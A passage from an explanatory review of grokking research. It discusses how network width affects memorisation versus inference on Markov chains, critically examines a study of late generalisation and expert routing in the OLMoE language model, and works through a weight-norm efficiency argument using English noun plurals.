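With two states, even 2,048 chains require storing fewer numbers than 64 chains with ten states, which would explain why retrieval remained ahead. The wider network needed 16 times as many chains before inference appeared. Quadrupling the width also gives the layers about 16 times as many weights, so the threshold may scale with storage capacity. Park and colleagues similarly suggest that larger networks have more parameters for memorising the tables.

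In Huang and colleagues' experiments on modular addition, by contrast, wider networks needed fewer examples to generalise. The difference is probably because the rule in modular addition can fit the training data perfectly, so switching to it doesn't make a network's predictions on that data worse. On the Markov chains, switching to inference does make them slightly worse, and a network with more room for storage can avoid this.

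### Late generalisation in language-model pretraining

Most language models train on each piece of text about once, whereas the networks in the arithmetic experiments train on the same examples thousands of times. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for late generalisation when a model trains on each text about once. They compared ten copies of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion weights, that were saved at equal intervals during its training.

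They took 10,000 passages from the training data for each of four fields (mathematics, programming, common sense and organic chemistry). They counted a passage as memorised once its loss fell below a threshold and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each copy to follow instructions and tested it on standard benchmarks.

Benchmark accuracy began to rise steadily only after the model had memorised a substantial number of passages. This number was larger for mathematics and programming than for the other two fields. Li and colleagues also matched groups of passages with similar benchmark questions. In the four mathematics pairs they show, accuracy rose after the loss on the passages had levelled off, and the delay was longer for passages memorised later. They call this local grokking because grokking happens at different times for different parts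 of the data.

Li and colleagues use a much weaker definition of memorisation than the one used for modular addition. They tested loss thresholds between 1.5 and 2.0 on the chemistry data, and a loss in that range means the model typically gives each correct token a probability of only 14% to 22%. A model that had stored a passage word for word would give much higher probabilities. They also note that the loss on a passage can level off before the model has seen it, which reflects a combination of things learned from other text. Many of the passages they count as memorised may therefore be ones the model predicts by generalising.

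The benchmark questions were grouped by when the model's answers became consistently correct, which also affects the shape of the curves. Accuracy on each group has to rise at that point, so a sharp rise is weak evidence that the model learned abruptly. Overall accuracy in each field does not depend on this grouping and is better evidence for a lag.

### Routes through the model

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Li and colleagues recorded each passage's route, meaning the experts that handled it in every layer. To compare two routes, they counted how many experts they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other.

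The routes were nearly the same at first, became more different as the model learned, and then grew more alike again within each field after the loss had levelled off. This late convergence was strongest in the early layers, while routes in the last layer became more different. Routes for mathematics did not move steadily closer to routes for programming, so the effect was not a general simplification of the model. Li and colleagues interpret it as a shift from processing each passage separately to sharing computation across related passages.

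The difference between routes correlated with benchmark accuracy at −0.93 to −0.98. These figures come from at most ten copies of one model, all taken from the part of training in which accuracy was already rising. Over so few points, any two quantities that change steadily will correlate strongly. For example, a moving average of the training loss correlated with accuracy at up to +0.87, although a higher loss should go with worse performance.

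A second measure, which tracks how smoothly each route passes from one layer to the next, had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. But Li and colleagues' formula for it assigns higher values to less smooth routes, which contradicts their interpretation of the positive correlation. They also prove that simpler routing lowers an upper limit on a model's error. The proof covers a single layer with a fixed router and experts that stay close to their starting weights, so it does not describe how routes change during training.

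The study provides some evidence that a large model keeps reorganising its computation after the loss on given passages has stopped falling. Li and colleagues did not identify a memorising or a generalising circuit, or measure the norm of either. Zhu and colleagues' experiments on critical data size in text classification had the same limitation.

### Efficiency when no circuit does the whole task

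In a language model, each circuit helps with only some of the text, so one cannot compare two circuits by the norm each needs to produce the same logits on the whole training set.

Suppose a network has to learn the plurals of 100 English nouns, 95 of which just add "-s". It could store all 100 plurals in a lookup table, or it could combine a rule for the regular nouns with a table of the five exceptions. If each stored plural adds s to the squared norm and the rule adds r, the totals are 100s for the full table and r + 5s for the combination, so the combination is more efficient if r is less than 95s. This compares two complete solutions, though, and the second needs both its rule and its memorised exceptions to fit the training set.

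The efficiency of one part also depends on the others. A stored entry for "cats" is very useful in a network without the rule but adds almost nothing to one that has it. One could measure how much a circuit lowers the loss per unit of squared norm it adds, but the result would depend on the order in which the circuits were added. It would also depend on how common the relevant text is, as with the pronoun rule that Li and Sreedhar's language model lost.

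The strength of weight decay should matter more in this situation than in a contest between two circuits that both fit all the data. A network can leave an exception unlearned, which means a higher loss on that example. Storing the exception lowers the regularised loss only if it reduces the average loss by more than λ/2 times the squared norm it adds. This is consistent with Doshi and colleagues' finding that strong weight decay made networks forget most of their wrong labels but keep the rule.
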